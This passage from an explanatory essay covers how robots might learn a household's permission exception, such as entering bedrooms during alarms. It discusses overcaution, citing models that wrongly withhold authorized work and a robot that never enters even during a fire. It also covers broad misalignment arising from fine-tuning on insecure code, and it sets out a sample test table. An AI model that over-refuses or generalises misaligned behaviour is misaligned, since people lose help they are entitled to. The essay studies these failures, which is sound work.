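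The choice of label could determine whether a robot keeps a permission it was trained on. Suppose developers fine-tune a robot on recordings of robots entering closed bedrooms during alarms. If they add the label "You enter closed bedrooms", the robot may stop entering once the label is removed, just as the model stopped speaking Spanish. If they add "You ignore people's privacy" instead, the robot may still enter during alarms without becoming intrusive elsewhere, just as the other model kept writing insecure code. This is a guess based on the two experiments, and neither tested permissions.

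The protection is also incomplete. Tan and colleagues could still bring out broad misalignment by telling the fine-tuned model that it writes insecure code. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that the instructions used during training to provide this protection often fail to produce the unwanted behaviour in the model before fine-tuning, and cites evidence that they protect better when they do produce it. For one family's exception, a note with a clear scope seems better than fine-tuning, because Mara can read and delete the note.

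### What a proper test would measure

A test of learned exceptions should begin with a correction instead of a written rule. Mara would tell the robot "go in" at her door during an evening alarm, and in a new session the robot would face situations such as these. The testers would need to know in advance what the household wants the robot to do in each one.

| Situation | Right action | Purpose |
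|---|---|---|
| Alarm in the morning, at Tom's door | Enter | Held-out exception |
| Alarm test, at Mara's door | Stay out | Near miss |
| Alarm that stopped a minute ago | Stay out | Near miss |
| Oven timer beeping | Stay out | Near miss |
| Quiet evening, laundry to collect | Stay out | Ordinary case |

A held-out exception is one that the lesson covers but didn't show, so the robot can't pass by repeating what it did before. The near misses test whether it applies the exception too broadly. The testers should run the same situations without the correction, as Liang and colleagues did, to find out what the robot would have done anyway. They should also use Kim and colleagues' reversal by teaching some robots the opposite rule, such as keeping bedroom doors shut during alarms to hold back the smoke.

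The results should give separate rates for wrong entries and wrong refusals. *DelegationBench* (2026) points out that Zhang and colleagues' tasks measure only overreach, and cites another study in which models wrongly held back authorized work far more often than they wrongly allowed unsafe work. Overall accuracy can hide either error. Suppose a test has 90 situations where the robot should stay out and 10 where it should enter. A robot that never enters, even when someone is asleep in a fire, gets 90% right. A robot that enters all 10 times it should, but also enters 10 times when it shouldn't, such as during alarm tests, gets the same score.

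A robot also has to pass about 300 independent near misses without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 1%. The arithmetic is the same as for rare alarms.
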